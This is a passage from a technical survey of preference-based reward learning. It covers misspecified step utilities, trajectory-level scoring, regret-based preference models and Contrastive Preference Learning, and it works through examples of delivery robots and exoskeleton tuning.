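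The manager compares clips of the two ways across, and her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. She prefers the carpet 73% of the time when the wheels are dry and 5% of the time when they are wet. If half the carpet clips show wet wheels, she prefers the carpet in 39% of comparisons, and the carpet scores 0.45 lower than the tiles in the best fit. If only one in ten carpet clips shows wet wheels, she prefers the carpet in 66% of comparisons, and it scores 0.68 higher than the tiles.

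Her standard is the same in both cases, but the learned reward depends on which clips she happened to see. If the robot learns from the first set and then always takes the dry corridor, it will keep to the tiles and score 1 when it could have scored 2. New comparisons can correct this mistake, but no amount of data will make a single number equal to both 2 and −2. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that no choice of its parameters can reproduce the process behind the data.

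The missing information may also be the judge's own mental state. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) cites evidence from neuroscience that partly hidden internal states affect how people respond to what they see. A manager who has just watched three robots dirty her carpet might judge the fourth more harshly. The paper treats such a state as a hidden variable that influences feedback, even when the agent can fully observe its environment.

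Sometimes the judge sees less than the agent's state contains. The standard rewards for the simulated robots penalise large joint torques, which a video does not show. Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because they made the standard rewards a poor guide to what a human viewer would prefer.

### Enlarging the state

Defenders of step utilities can reply that the problem is the state, which should include whatever the judge responds to. If the state records whether the wheels are wet, the carpet can have two numbers, 2 and −2, and the sum is correct again. Christiano and colleagues similarly made the reward depend on the last four observations in Atari, where a single frame can't show which way a ball is moving. For tasks in which the agent sees even less, they suggested a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step and can use the whole history.

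Adding information to the state makes learning harder. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and the regret rate for Dueling Posterior Sampling is proportional to that number, so ten such facts could multiply it by 1,024. In the extreme case, the state is the entire history. Any trajectory utility can then be written as a step utility that assigns the trajectory's whole score to the last step and 0 to every other step. The sum of step utilities is then never misspecified, but the Bellman equation saves little computation, because histories that have diverged never reach the same state again.

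Often the agent can't observe the missing fact at all and has to infer it. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study agents that replace the hidden state with a belief b, the probability of each possible state given the observations and actions so far. The reward for an action is then its expected value under that belief:

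r(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a).

The agent computes its beliefs with a model it has learned from data, so errors in the model cause errors in the beliefs, then in the features of each trajectory, and then in the learned reward.

Suppose the robot's wheels are wet half the time and its moisture sensor is right 80% of the time. The correct probability that the wheels are wet is 0.8 after a "wet" reading and 0.2 after a "dry" one. Crossing the carpet with wet wheels scores 4 less than crossing it with dry ones, so the expected scores of a crossing after each reading differ by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If the robot's model sets the sensor's accuracy at only 60%, its probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which differ by only 0.2. If the judge's choices reflect the true gap of 2.4, the learner can fit them only by setting the penalty for wet wheels at 12 instead of 4. More comparisons would bring the estimate closer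 to 12.

Zolnouri and Cayci prove an upper bound on the learned reward's error that separates these effects. One part of the bound shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The other part depends on the average error ε in the beliefs and is of order √ε when ε is small. More comparisons do not directly reduce this second part, so at some point improving the model helps more than questioning the judge again.

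The theorem assumes that the judge's choices follow the scores under the correct beliefs, which depend only on what the agent could observe. The office manager doesn't fit this assumption, because she can see whether the carpet has marks.

Belief errors can also build up, because the agent uses the same faulty model at every update. Zolnouri and Cayci show that if a quantity α is less than 1, the expected error stays below 1/(1 − α) times their bound on the error from a single update. This factor is 2 when α is 0.5 and 10 when α is 0.9. The value of α is small when different states tend to lead to the same next states, which makes old errors fade. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that requiring α to be less than 1 can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments. The parcel robot's building is one such environment. Moving forward leads from the corridor to the hall and from the hall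 to the desk, with no overlap, so α is at least 1 and the guarantee doesn't apply.

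## The view that whole trajectories should be scored

A trajectory utility assigns one number, U(τ), to everything a delivery robot does between the dock and the desk, just as an office manager judges a finished delivery by looking at the carpet.

Much of what people care about can only be judged over a whole sequence. For example, Wirth and colleagues compare a jerky movement towards a goal with a straight one. Each position in the jerky movement might look fine in a still picture.

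Choosing a policy doesn't require the Markov assumption either. The expected utility of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ_τ Pr(τ | π) U(τ),

the average score of the trajectories that the policy produces. The formula holds whether or not U is a sum over steps, and anyone who can run the policy can estimate J by running it several times and averaging the scores. The policy itself may also depend on history. A robot that remembers whether it came through the kitchen can use this information in the hall, and the formula stays the same.

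### Fitting the score

Recall the manager's scores for crossing the hall: 2 for the carpet with dry wheels, −2 for the carpet with wet wheels and 1 for the tiles. A weighted sum of two features is enough to describe this standard. The first is 1 if the robot crossed the carpet, and the second is 1 if it crossed the carpet after going through the kitchen. Otherwise they are 0. With ψ(τ) for the list of features and θ for the weights,

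U(τ) = θ · ψ(τ).

The weights (1, −4) reproduce the manager's standard. The tiles score 0, and the carpet scores 1 with dry wheels and −3 with wet ones. The differences between these scores are the same as between her own. Somebody still has to think of the second feature, but the robot's state doesn't have to include it.

As with linear step utilities, the weights agree with a preference for τ₁ over τ₂ if this difference is positive:

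d = θ · (ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂)).

Wirth and colleagues point out that a loss that counts the judgements the weights get wrong is hard to minimise and doesn't reflect how badly the weights violate each judgement. Two other losses, both functions of the preferred trajectory's lead d, are more common. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d), is zero once the lead is at least 1. The sigmoid loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵈ), is the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as d grows but never reaches zero. If the weights favour the wrong trajectory by 1, the hinge loss is 2 and the sigmoid loss is 1.31.

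Suppose both weights start at 0 and the manager prefers a crossing of the carpet after the corridor, with features (1, 0), to one after the kitchen, with features (1, 1). The difference in features is (0, −1) and d is 0, so the hinge loss is 1 and the sigmoid loss is 0.69. With a step size of 1, one step of gradient descent on the hinge loss adds the difference to the weights, giving (0, −1). Now d is 1, the loss is zero, and further steps change nothing. With the sigmoid loss, the step is the difference multiplied by the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, which is 0.5 here. The new weights are (0, −0.5), and the probability of the manager's choice rises from 0.5 to 0.62. A second step lowers the second weight by another 0.38.

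The manager makes two further judgements, preferring the carpet to the tiles when the wheels are dry and the tiles to the carpet when they are wet. The smallest weights that satisfy all three judgements with a margin of 1 are (1, −2). A ranking support vector machine, which minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights, finds these weights if it penalises violations heavily enough. They put the three kinds of crossing in the right order, but a wet crossing of the carpet scores only 1 less than a crossing of the tiles, whereas for the manager it is 3 worse.

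A Bayesian method keeps a probability for every possible set of weights instead of settling on one. It starts from a prior and multiplies it by the probability of each judgement:

Pr(θ | judgements) ∝ Pr(θ) × ∏ᵢ P(judgement i | θ).

Suppose that the first weight is 1, and that the second is equally likely to be 0, −2 or −4. The manager picks the tiles over the carpet for a robot with wet wheels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this choice is 0.27, 0.73 or 0.95, respectively. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives posterior probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 0.49, and the average second weight moves from −2 to −2.7. With many continuous weights, the exact calculation is impossible. Some researchers approximate the posterior by random sampling, which Wirth and colleagues say takes a lot of computation.

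### Choosing a policy by its average score

Most algorithms of this kind search for a policy by trial and error. They create candidates by randomly changing the parameters of the best policy so far. They run each candidate several times, score every trajectory with the current utility and average the scores. The candidate with the highest average becomes the starting point for the next round. Occasionally, they show the judge a new trajectory next to the best one she has seen and refit the utility to her answer.

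Suppose the corridor is closed on 40% of days, and on those days the robot has to go through the kitchen. The table gives the expected utility of three policies for crossing the hall, with separate columns for utilities calculated using the support vector machine's weights, the Bayesian average and the manager's own standard.

| Policy in the hall | Weights (1, −2) | Bayesian average | Manager's standard |
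|---|---|---|---|
| Always carpet | 0.2 | −0.08 | −0.6 |
| Always tiles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carpet only after the corridor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three utilities rank the policy that remembers its route highest. A robot without memory has to choose between the other two policies, and with the weights (1, −2) it wrongly chooses the carpet. These weights get every comparison right, but expected utility also depends on how much worse the bad outcome is. The Bayesian average narrowly gives the right choice, but a different prior could have reversed it.

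The estimates also need enough runs to distinguish the policies. Under the weights (1, −2), the average score of "always carpet" over ten runs has a standard error of about 0.3, which is larger than the 0.2 gap between the first two policies. An algorithm that compares hundreds of candidates therefore needs a simulator or many runs on a physical robot.

### APRIL and the choice of the next question

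The expert's time is usually scarcer than the robot's, so the choice of which trajectory to show her next matters. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) presents an algorithm for settings such as swarm robotics, where an expert cannot write a reward or demonstrate the right behaviour but can recognise an improvement. In each round, the robot shows the expert one new trajectory, and she compares it with the best so far.

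APRIL chooses the new demonstration by its expected utility of selection. After the comparison, the expert will keep whichever trajectory is better, so the value of showing her τ is the expected score of the winner:

EUS(τ) = E_θ[max(U(τ), U(τ*))],

where τ* is the best trajectory so far and the average runs over the weights that fit her previous answers. Suppose that τ* scores 2 under all of these weights. One candidate is certain to score 2.1. Another scores 3.5 under half the weights and 0 under the other half, for an average of only 1.75. The first has an expected utility of selection of 2.1 and the second has 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.75, so APRIL shows the expert the second. If it turns out badly, she still has τ*.

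Averaging over all the weights takes too long, so APRIL fits a ranking support vector machine twice, once as if the expert would prefer the new trajectory and once as if she wouldn't. It uses the two resulting sets of weights instead of the full average and gives more importance to the one that fits more easily. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation loses the exact criterion's near-optimality guarantee.

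They tested APRIL on two simulated tasks, with a program as the judge. In one, an underpowered car has to get up a hill. In the other, the policy sets a cancer patient's drug dose each month for a year, and the judge prefers the treatment that ends with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. On both tasks, APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert demonstration. CMA-ES, a general-purpose evolutionary search, hadn't caught up by the end of the experiment.

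APRIL grouped the agent's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described a trajectory by the fraction of time it spent in each one. For trajectories of equal length, the resulting score is an average of step scores, so it can't express the manager's rule that the carpet is good after the corridor and bad after the kitchen. The score didn't match the judge's standard in the cancer task either, because the judge looked only at the final month, but it still led to good treatment.

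### Scoring the controller's settings

Sometimes the algorithm doesn't need to describe the trajectory. In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee, 2016), a robot arm learned to pass a water bottle to a person who might be standing still or moving past. Seven numbers controlled the handover, including the arm's stiffness in each direction and how readily the fingers let go. The researchers learned a utility function directly over these seven numbers and the speed of the person's hand.

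They used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. If people liked a handover with a certain stiffness, the model predicts that they will also like one with slightly more. It also estimates how much people would like settings that nobody has tried, and how uncertain each estimate is. People could compare two handovers or rate one from 1 to 10, and the model combined both kinds of answer. They mostly gave ratings when a handover was very good or very bad.

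The algorithm collected feedback on 40 handovers before its first update and on ten more before each later one. At each update, it drew many settings from the current policy, scored them with the model instead of trying them on the real arm, and shifted the policy towards those with high scores. A limit on the size of each shift kept the policy close to settings that people had judged.

Over five repetitions, the average estimated score rose from 6.8 to about 8 out of 10. The robot learned to turn the bottle more freely, with a rotational stiffness of 1.29 instead of 2.75 newton-metres per radian. It also learned to make the arm much less stiff vertically when the person's hand moved fast, which reduced the force on the person. These adjustments are physically sensible, but the scores are weaker evidence than a blind comparison of the old and new policies because they come from the learned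 model. Kupcsik and colleagues tested only one object and a few people. Wirth and colleagues add that it is unclear how many preferences the method used and how close it came to the best possible policy.

Blind comparisons do exist for exoskeletons, powered frames that a person wears to walk. Users judge comfort over a whole stretch of walking, and no standard measurement captures it. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm called CoSpar, which also models the user's utility with a Gaussian process. CoSpar samples a utility function from the posterior and selects the gait that this function rates highest. The user walks with it and reports whether that gait was better than the previous one. The user can also suggest a change, such as a longer step.

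Three people without mobility impairments each tried 20 gaits, chosen from 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each then ranked three gaits without knowing how the model had scored them. All three rankings matched the model's.

CoSpar keeps an estimate for every combination of settings, which would mean a million estimates for six settings with ten values each. The same group's next algorithm, LineCoSpar, considers only the gaits along a random line through the one currently estimated to be best, plus the gaits that already have feedback. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) used it to tune six settings for six people, with 30 trials each. Every participant then compared their predicted best gait with four random gaits, without knowing that the test phase had begun. The predicted best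 gait won 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four people preferred it every time, but the method did poorly for one person, who preferred it only once.

Researchers have recently tried to learn more from each trial. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six parameters of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds, each comparing two settings, and report a validation accuracy of 90.7%. The tuned device lowered metabolic rate by about 15% compared with walking unassisted, though this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the tuning from that of the motors.

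Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, fitted one utility to both the settings and the conditions of use, such as walking speed, so that a judgement at one speed also counts towards the estimate at nearby speeds. In a reanalysis of data from nine adults, with five trials per condition, this method's estimates correlated more strongly with estimates based on all the data than those from fitting each condition separately (0.72 versus 0.64 for ankle devices and 0.53 versus 0.48 for elbow devices). In simulations, sharing data made the estimates worse when preferences changed abruptly between conditions. Baek and colleagues have not yet shown that the method helps people while they are using a device.

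### Learning what to remember

In all these studies, somebody chose the features or the settings. A neural network can instead learn which parts of the history matter. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read a segment in order. At each step it produces a score r̂ₜ that can depend on everything so far in the segment. It also gives each step an importance weight wₜ, which depends on the whole segment. The utility is the weighted sum

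U = Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ,

and training fits it to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. For the manager, such a network could give a low score to crossing the carpet whenever the kitchen appears earlier in the clip. It could also give that step a large weight and the uneventful moves small ones.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the scores r̂ₜ as rewards. Part of the problem returns if the policy has no access to the robot's history, because the reward for crossing the carpet will then seem to vary at random and the policy can at best respond to the average. The clip must also be long enough to include the kitchen.

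*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) addressed the policy's lack of memory. Multiple-instance learning uses labels on groups to learn about the individual items in them. Here, the groups are trajectories and the items are their steps. A recurrent network scores each step using a running summary of the past, and is trained so that the sum of the scores matches the trajectory's label. The agent then receives the same summary as part of its state, so the reward no longer depends on anything hidden from the agent. The labels were numerical returns, not comparisons. Akrour and colleagues had already suggested a similar approach for comparisons, since an expert might like or dislike a trajectory because of one fragment.

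If someone can write down the rule, the network doesn't have to learn it. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses a finite automaton, a list of stages with rules for moving between them, to describe a task. In one of its games, the agent has to find a key, open a chest to get a sword, pick up a shield and then fight a dragon. The automaton keeps track of what the agent has done, and a program, rather than a person, ranks trajectories by how many subgoals they completed in the right order. If two trajectories completed equally many, the one that ended closer to the next subgoal ranks higher.

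The algorithm fits a reward to these rankings with the hinge loss. The reward depends on the state, the action and the automaton's current stage, so it is a step utility on an enlarged state, learned from judgements of whole trajectories.

Alinejad and colleagues prove that the learned policy is near-optimal for the true, history-dependent objective under four conditions:

1. Whenever the automaton ranks one trajectory above another, its true return is higher by at least a fixed amount.
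2. Some reward of the permitted form can reproduce the true ordering of the relevant trajectories.
3. With high probability, the learned return of most trajectories is within ε_r of the true return.
4. The states and actions are finite in number, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The policy's expected return is then at most ε_r + ε_t below the best possible, where ε_t accounts for the trajectories on which the learned return is wrong by more than ε_r.

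The theorem depends mostly on the third condition, which rankings alone can't guarantee. If three trajectories have true returns of 3, 2 and 1, learned returns of 30, 20 and 10 give the same ranking but are wrong by up to 27. This error is harmless, because multiplying every return by ten doesn't change the best policy. Learned returns of 3, 2.9 and 1 also keep the ranking, but they could lead to the wrong choice between a certain return of 2 and a gamble on 3 or 1. The theorem assumes such errors are small but doesn't bound ε_t, which could be large if the new policy often produces trajectories unlike those in the training data.

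In the experiments, agents generally learned more efficiently from the learned reward than from hand-written rewards for the same subgoals. The tests included simulations of four small grid worlds, a warehouse robot and a vehicle with limited energy. In each test, the automaton was correct by design. Alinejad and colleagues acknowledge that building an automaton for a large environment can be difficult.

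### Complete responses from language models

Trajectory utilities are now most common in language model training. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the finished response is the trajectory. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model takes the prompt and the complete response and outputs one number. Scoring the whole response suits these comparisons because a single false sentence near the end can ruin an otherwise good answer.

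Summarisation was an early application. Abdelkareem and colleagues report that scores learned from preferences agreed better with human opinions of a summary than ROUGE, a standard measure based on the words a summary shares with a reference text.

Developers use the score in two ways. In training, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, typically by giving the whole score as a reward at the last token. The alternative is to leave the model as it is, sample several responses and return the one with the highest score, which is known as best-of-n sampling. If a model gives an excellent answer 20% of the time, eight samples contain at least one excellent answer 83% of the time, and the reward model only has to recognise it. This is policy selection by trajectory utility in its simplest form, with no credit assignment and no change to the policy's parameters. (Direct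 Preference Optimization, by contrast, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.)

A utility that works well for best-of-n sampling may not work well for training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models mainly by whether they give the best of four responses the highest score. Reward models that did well on this test also tended to do well in best-of-n sampling, but a good result didn't ensure success in training, which also depended on how closely the reward model was related to the model being trained. Training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model may never have seen, whereas best-of-n sampling can only pick from responses the original model writes.

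### Does the search scale?

The main objection to scoring whole trajectories is that it makes a good policy harder to find. Wirth and colleagues write that methods which search directly over a policy's parameters ignore the temporal structure of the task, so they need many trajectories and typically work with fewer than a hundred parameters. A run of 500 steps gets a single score, and a low score doesn't show which of the 500 actions to change. With a step utility, the agent can use the Bellman equation to apply what it learns about one state to its estimates for every state that leads there.

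One reply is to search over fewer parameters. The handover needed seven and the gaits needed six, because engineers had already built controllers that could pass a bottle or take a step. LineCoSpar searches along one line at a time, which keeps its computing time roughly constant as the number of parameters grows, but people still have to walk with enough gaits to show what they like. None of these studies went beyond seven parameters.

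APRIL learns the utility in one space and searches for policies in another. It searches over the weights of a neural network, which had 37 weights for the car and 397 for the cancer treatment. Akrour and colleagues had found earlier that a utility over such weights was hard to learn, because a tiny change in one weight can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and behave completely differently from then on. APRIL instead learns the utility over the fraction of time spent in each cluster of readings, which describes behaviour more directly, so it needs fewer comparisons. The handover study could learn a utility over the parameters themselves because they were physical quantities, and a small change in stiffness has a small effect. APRIL still had to run each candidate to find out how it behaved, which was easy in simulation but wouldn't be on a swarm of real robots.

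Policy gradient methods offer a more general reply. They don't try random changes to the parameters but calculate how each parameter affects the probability of the actions the agent took. For any trajectory utility,

∇J(π) = E[U(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)],

where hₜ is the history up to step t and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the policy's parameters. The formula makes no use of the Markov property, and it works for policies with billions of parameters, as the training of language models on response-level scores demonstrates. So the limit of about a hundred parameters applies to one kind of search and not to trajectory utilities in general.

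However, the formula multiplies every action in a trajectory by the same number. If the robot makes one bad move and 499 good ones, a low score makes all 500 less probable, and only averaging over many trajectories reveals which move was bad. This is less of a problem for language models, partly because they start from a trained model that already writes plausible answers, so even the first samples include some worth reinforcing. A robot that starts with random weights may produce thousands of equally bad trajectories.

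## The view that preferences reveal advantages rather than rewards

Someone comparing two short clips of a delivery van may prefer the one in which the van drives more sensibly, even if it earned less reward. An algorithm that scores each clip by the rewards inside it can't represent this preference. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge a clip by how far it departs from the best behaviour available. If so, comparisons provide information about each action's optimal advantage rather than directly about its reward.

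### Two scores for the same segment

The partial return of a segment is the sum of its rewards, Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ). To define regret, let V*(s) be the best expected total from state s, as in the Bellman equation, and let Q*(s, a) be the expected total if the agent takes action a there and behaves optimally afterwards. Then

regret(σ) = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)].

The optimal advantage A*(s, a) is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), so a segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages. Regret is zero if every action in the segment was optimal and positive otherwise. In the Bradley-Terry model, U can be either the partial return or the negative of the regret.

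Suppose a van receives a reward of 50 for the move that reaches its destination, −2 for any other move on brick, and −1 for any other move on smooth road, with no discounting. From a junction, three moves over brick take the van to a spot next to the destination, and three moves along a smooth side road take it to a dead end. The best total reward from the junction is −6 + 50 = 44. From the dead end, the van has to drive back to the junction first, so the best total is −3 + 44 = 41.

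If nothing is random, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and the regret is V* at the start minus the sum of the partial return and V* at the end. For the brick road this is 44 − (−6 + 50) = 0, and for the side road it is 44 − (−3 + 41) = 6.

| | Over the brick | Into the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −6 | −3 |
| Best total still to come | 50 | 41 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |
| Chance of being preferred, if judges go by partial return | 5% | 95% |
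| Chance of being preferred, if judges go by regret | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The two models agree if both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task without any random events. The choice between them therefore matters most for short clips, which end before the consequences of the actions they show.

In the parcel robot's building, turning right at the dock has an advantage of −5.33 − (−3) = −2.33. The regret of the kitchen route is 2.33 whether or not the robot slips, because slipping is not a decision. A judge who went by results would find a crossing without a slip only 2 worse than the corridor route, and a crossing with one slip 5 worse. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* treats judging by results as a separate model, called change in expected return, which adds the rewards the agent actually received to the change in V* from the start of the segment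 to its end.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour and prefer a good decision to a bad one that happened to pay off, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. They suspect that people can judge by either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

### The delivery study

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues recruited paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van gained $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Road surfaces, coins and roadblocks affected the cost of other moves. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, leaving 1,812 preferences from 50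 people.

The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to a typical probability, for the answer a person gave, of about 54% under partial return, 57% under regret and 50% under guessing. Regret predicts better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return, where people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

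The researchers also used the regret and partial return models to fit reward functions to the answers, then computed the best policy for each reward function. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the partial return model, which did worse than a van moving at random without that batch.

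People couldn't easily work out the best route from most positions in the game, so the regret model's assumption about expertise was partly false, but the model still did well. Because nothing in the game was random, regret and change in expected return were identical, so we can't tell from this study whether people judge decisions or results.

Fitting a reward with the regret model also takes more work, because V* and Q* change every time the algorithm adjusts the reward. Knox and colleagues approximated them using a set of policies prepared in advance. They calculated each policy's value from its expected feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng did for driving, and used the highest value in each state to approximate V*. The method worked on small grids with linear rewards.

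### What perfect data would determine

Knox and colleagues prove that their regret model is identifiable, in a sense close to the survey's criterion. Suppose a judge who follows the model compares every pair of segments of some length, infinitely often. Any reward function that fits these comparisons perfectly under the same model has the same set of optimal policies as the judge's own reward function.

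The proof uses the fact that regret has a minimum of zero. Segments with zero regret rank above all others, so the comparisons identify them. These segments contain all the optimal actions and no others. A reward function that fits the comparisons perfectly must rank the same segments highest, so it must make the same actions optimal. The proof holds even if the judge never makes a mistake.

The partial return model lacks this guarantee. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the 11 were a 9. In both cases, an error-free judge who compares partial returns ranks the risky action's good result first, the safe result second and the bad result last, so the comparisons can't show which action is optimal. A judge who compares regret prefers either risky result to the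 safe one when the good result is 11, and prefers the safe result to both when it is 9.

Occasional mistakes in the preferences can help a learner that assumes partial return to estimate the gaps between returns, but they don't help it detect a constant added to every reward. Suppose each move has a reward of -1, so that the agent should reach a goal quickly. Adding 2 to every reward gives each move a reward of +1, and the agent then does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between segments of equal length stay the same because both sums rise by the same amount, but regret changes because different actions are now optimal.

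### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what an algorithm that assumes partial return learns if people actually judge by regret. Such an algorithm looks for a function g(s, a) whose sums over segments predict people's choices, and g need not be a reward. If the choices follow regret, the g that fits them is the optimal advantage.

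For the van, g would be 0 for each move along the brick road and −2 for each move further into the dead end. For the parcel robot, g would be −2.33 for turning right and 0 for every other move on the two routes. Crossing the kitchen would get 0, even though the programmer gave it a reward of −3, because a robot already in the kitchen has no better move available.

Using the exact advantage as a reward is harmless. The best action in each state gives 0 and all others give less, so no policy can collect more than 0 in total, and a policy collects 0 only by choosing a best action every time. The optimal policies are therefore the same as before. Potential shaping leads to the same result. If the potential of each state is V*(s), the expected shaped reward is

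E[r(s, a) + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a).

Ng and colleagues had recommended this potential because it makes a task particularly easy to learn. An agent with such a reward doesn't need to plan at all. It can act greedily, which here means taking the action with the highest number in each state. (If the dynamics change, these numbers go out of date, because they already include the consequences of each action.)

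This could explain why the agents that Christiano and colleagues trained sometimes learned better from the fitted reward than from the true one. In Enduro, for instance, judges gave agents credit for closing in on the next car, which improves their prospects before the game gives any reward.

In practice, an algorithm only approximates the advantages, so the highest number in a state may not be 0. Suppose every learned number in the van's task is 1.5 too high. Moves along the brick road and back out of the side road, which are best actions with an advantage of 0, now give 1.5, and a move into the side road gives −0.5. Driving into the side road and back therefore earns 1. A van that treats the numbers as rewards can earn more by repeating this loop forever than by making the delivery. A van that picks the action with the highest number in each state still takes the brick road, because 1.5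 is more than −0.5.

Knox and colleagues predicted that which method does better depends on whether the highest total around any loop is positive or negative. If it is positive, an agent that treats the numbers as rewards never finishes, which is bad for deliveries but suits a task that should go on indefinitely. If it is negative, the agent finishes as soon as it profitably can, which is wrong for a task that shouldn't end. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, the two methods performed differently in 75, and the prediction was right in 73 of those. When the researchers shifted the numbers so that the highest in every state was 0, the difference disappeared.

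That shift would be a mistake if people had judged by partial return, so Knox and colleagues don't recommend it. To give the fit a reference point, they suggest including segments that continue past the end of the task, where the added steps do nothing and have a reward fixed at 0. In their tests, this brought the highest numbers closer to 0, but not all the way.

In these experiments, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm also learned faster from the fitted advantages than from the true rewards. A program that followed the regret model generated all the preferences, so the experiments show what happens if people judge by regret. The evidence that people do judge this way comes from the delivery study.

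### Language models as a special case

Developers who train a language model on scores for whole responses usually treat each response as one action and maximise its reward separately. In a conversation with several turns, this amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, which ignores later turns. Preference comparisons can't justify that choice, because when each segment contains only one action, the partial return is that action's reward and the discount factor has no effect on the fit.

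Knox and colleagues point out that the procedure makes sense if the learned number is an advantage. An advantage already includes the effect of a response on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the response with the highest advantage at each turn is optimal. This interpretation requires no change to the code, but it assumes that judges consider the rest of the conversation when they compare two responses.

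### From an advantage to a policy

An algorithm that acts greedily on advantages still has to learn them first. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, fit a policy directly to the comparisons. They start from an objective that rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random:

E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − α log π(aₜ | sₜ))].

The second term is a bonus for choosing an action that had a low probability, and α sets its size. With V* and Q* now including this bonus for later steps, the agent in state s chooses its action probabilities to maximise

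Σₐ π(a | s) [Q*(s, a) − α log π(a | s)].

The solution makes each probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/α). The maximum is V*(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q*(s, a)/α), so exp(V*(s)/α) is exactly the sum needed to make the probabilities add up to 1. Hence

π*(a | s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/α) / exp(V*(s)/α) = exp(A*(s, a)/α),

and taking logarithms gives

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s).

The regret model scores a segment by its discounted sum of advantages, so the algorithm can replace each advantage with the logarithm of a probability:

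U(σ) = Σₜ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry model and minimising −log P trains the policy directly, without a reward model, value function or reinforcement learning. Suppose a judge compares single moves at the dock and prefers left 88% of the time. With α = 1, the best-fitting policy turns left with probability 0.88. Lowering α to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.98, because a smaller bonus for randomness makes the policy more deterministic.

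The method also avoids the van's problem with an added constant, because raising every log-probability by the same amount would make the probabilities sum to more than 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that any policy the method learns is optimal for some reward function under this objective, and that with unlimited data from a judge who follows the regret model, the method learns the optimal policy for the judge's own reward.

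When data are limited, many policies fit the preferences equally well, and some of them put high probability on actions that appear in none of the segments. To discourage this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. Without λ, raising the scores of both segments by 1 would leave the loss unchanged. With λ = 0.5, it increases the preferred segment's lead by 0.5 and lowers the loss, so the policy favours actions in the data.

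Contrastive Preference Learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. A program compared 64-step segments by their estimated regret. The segments came from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline learned a reward from the same comparisons and then trained a policy on it. With one comparison for every two segments, Contrastive Preference Learning did better than this baseline on five of the six tasks when the policy received the robot's state as numbers. When the policy received images, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks, but Contrastive Preference Learning trained 1.6 times as fast and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

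Results with human judgements were mixed. On four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons, the method clearly beat Preference Transformer on one (scoring 109 to its 87), roughly matched it on another and scored lower on two (48 to 77 in the worse case). Hejna and colleagues suggest that the judgements in that case may not follow the regret model, because one person made them using rules planned in advance. Because there were so few comparisons, they also had to train a separate model to predict preferences between whole segments and use it to label more pairs.

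### Direct Preference Optimization

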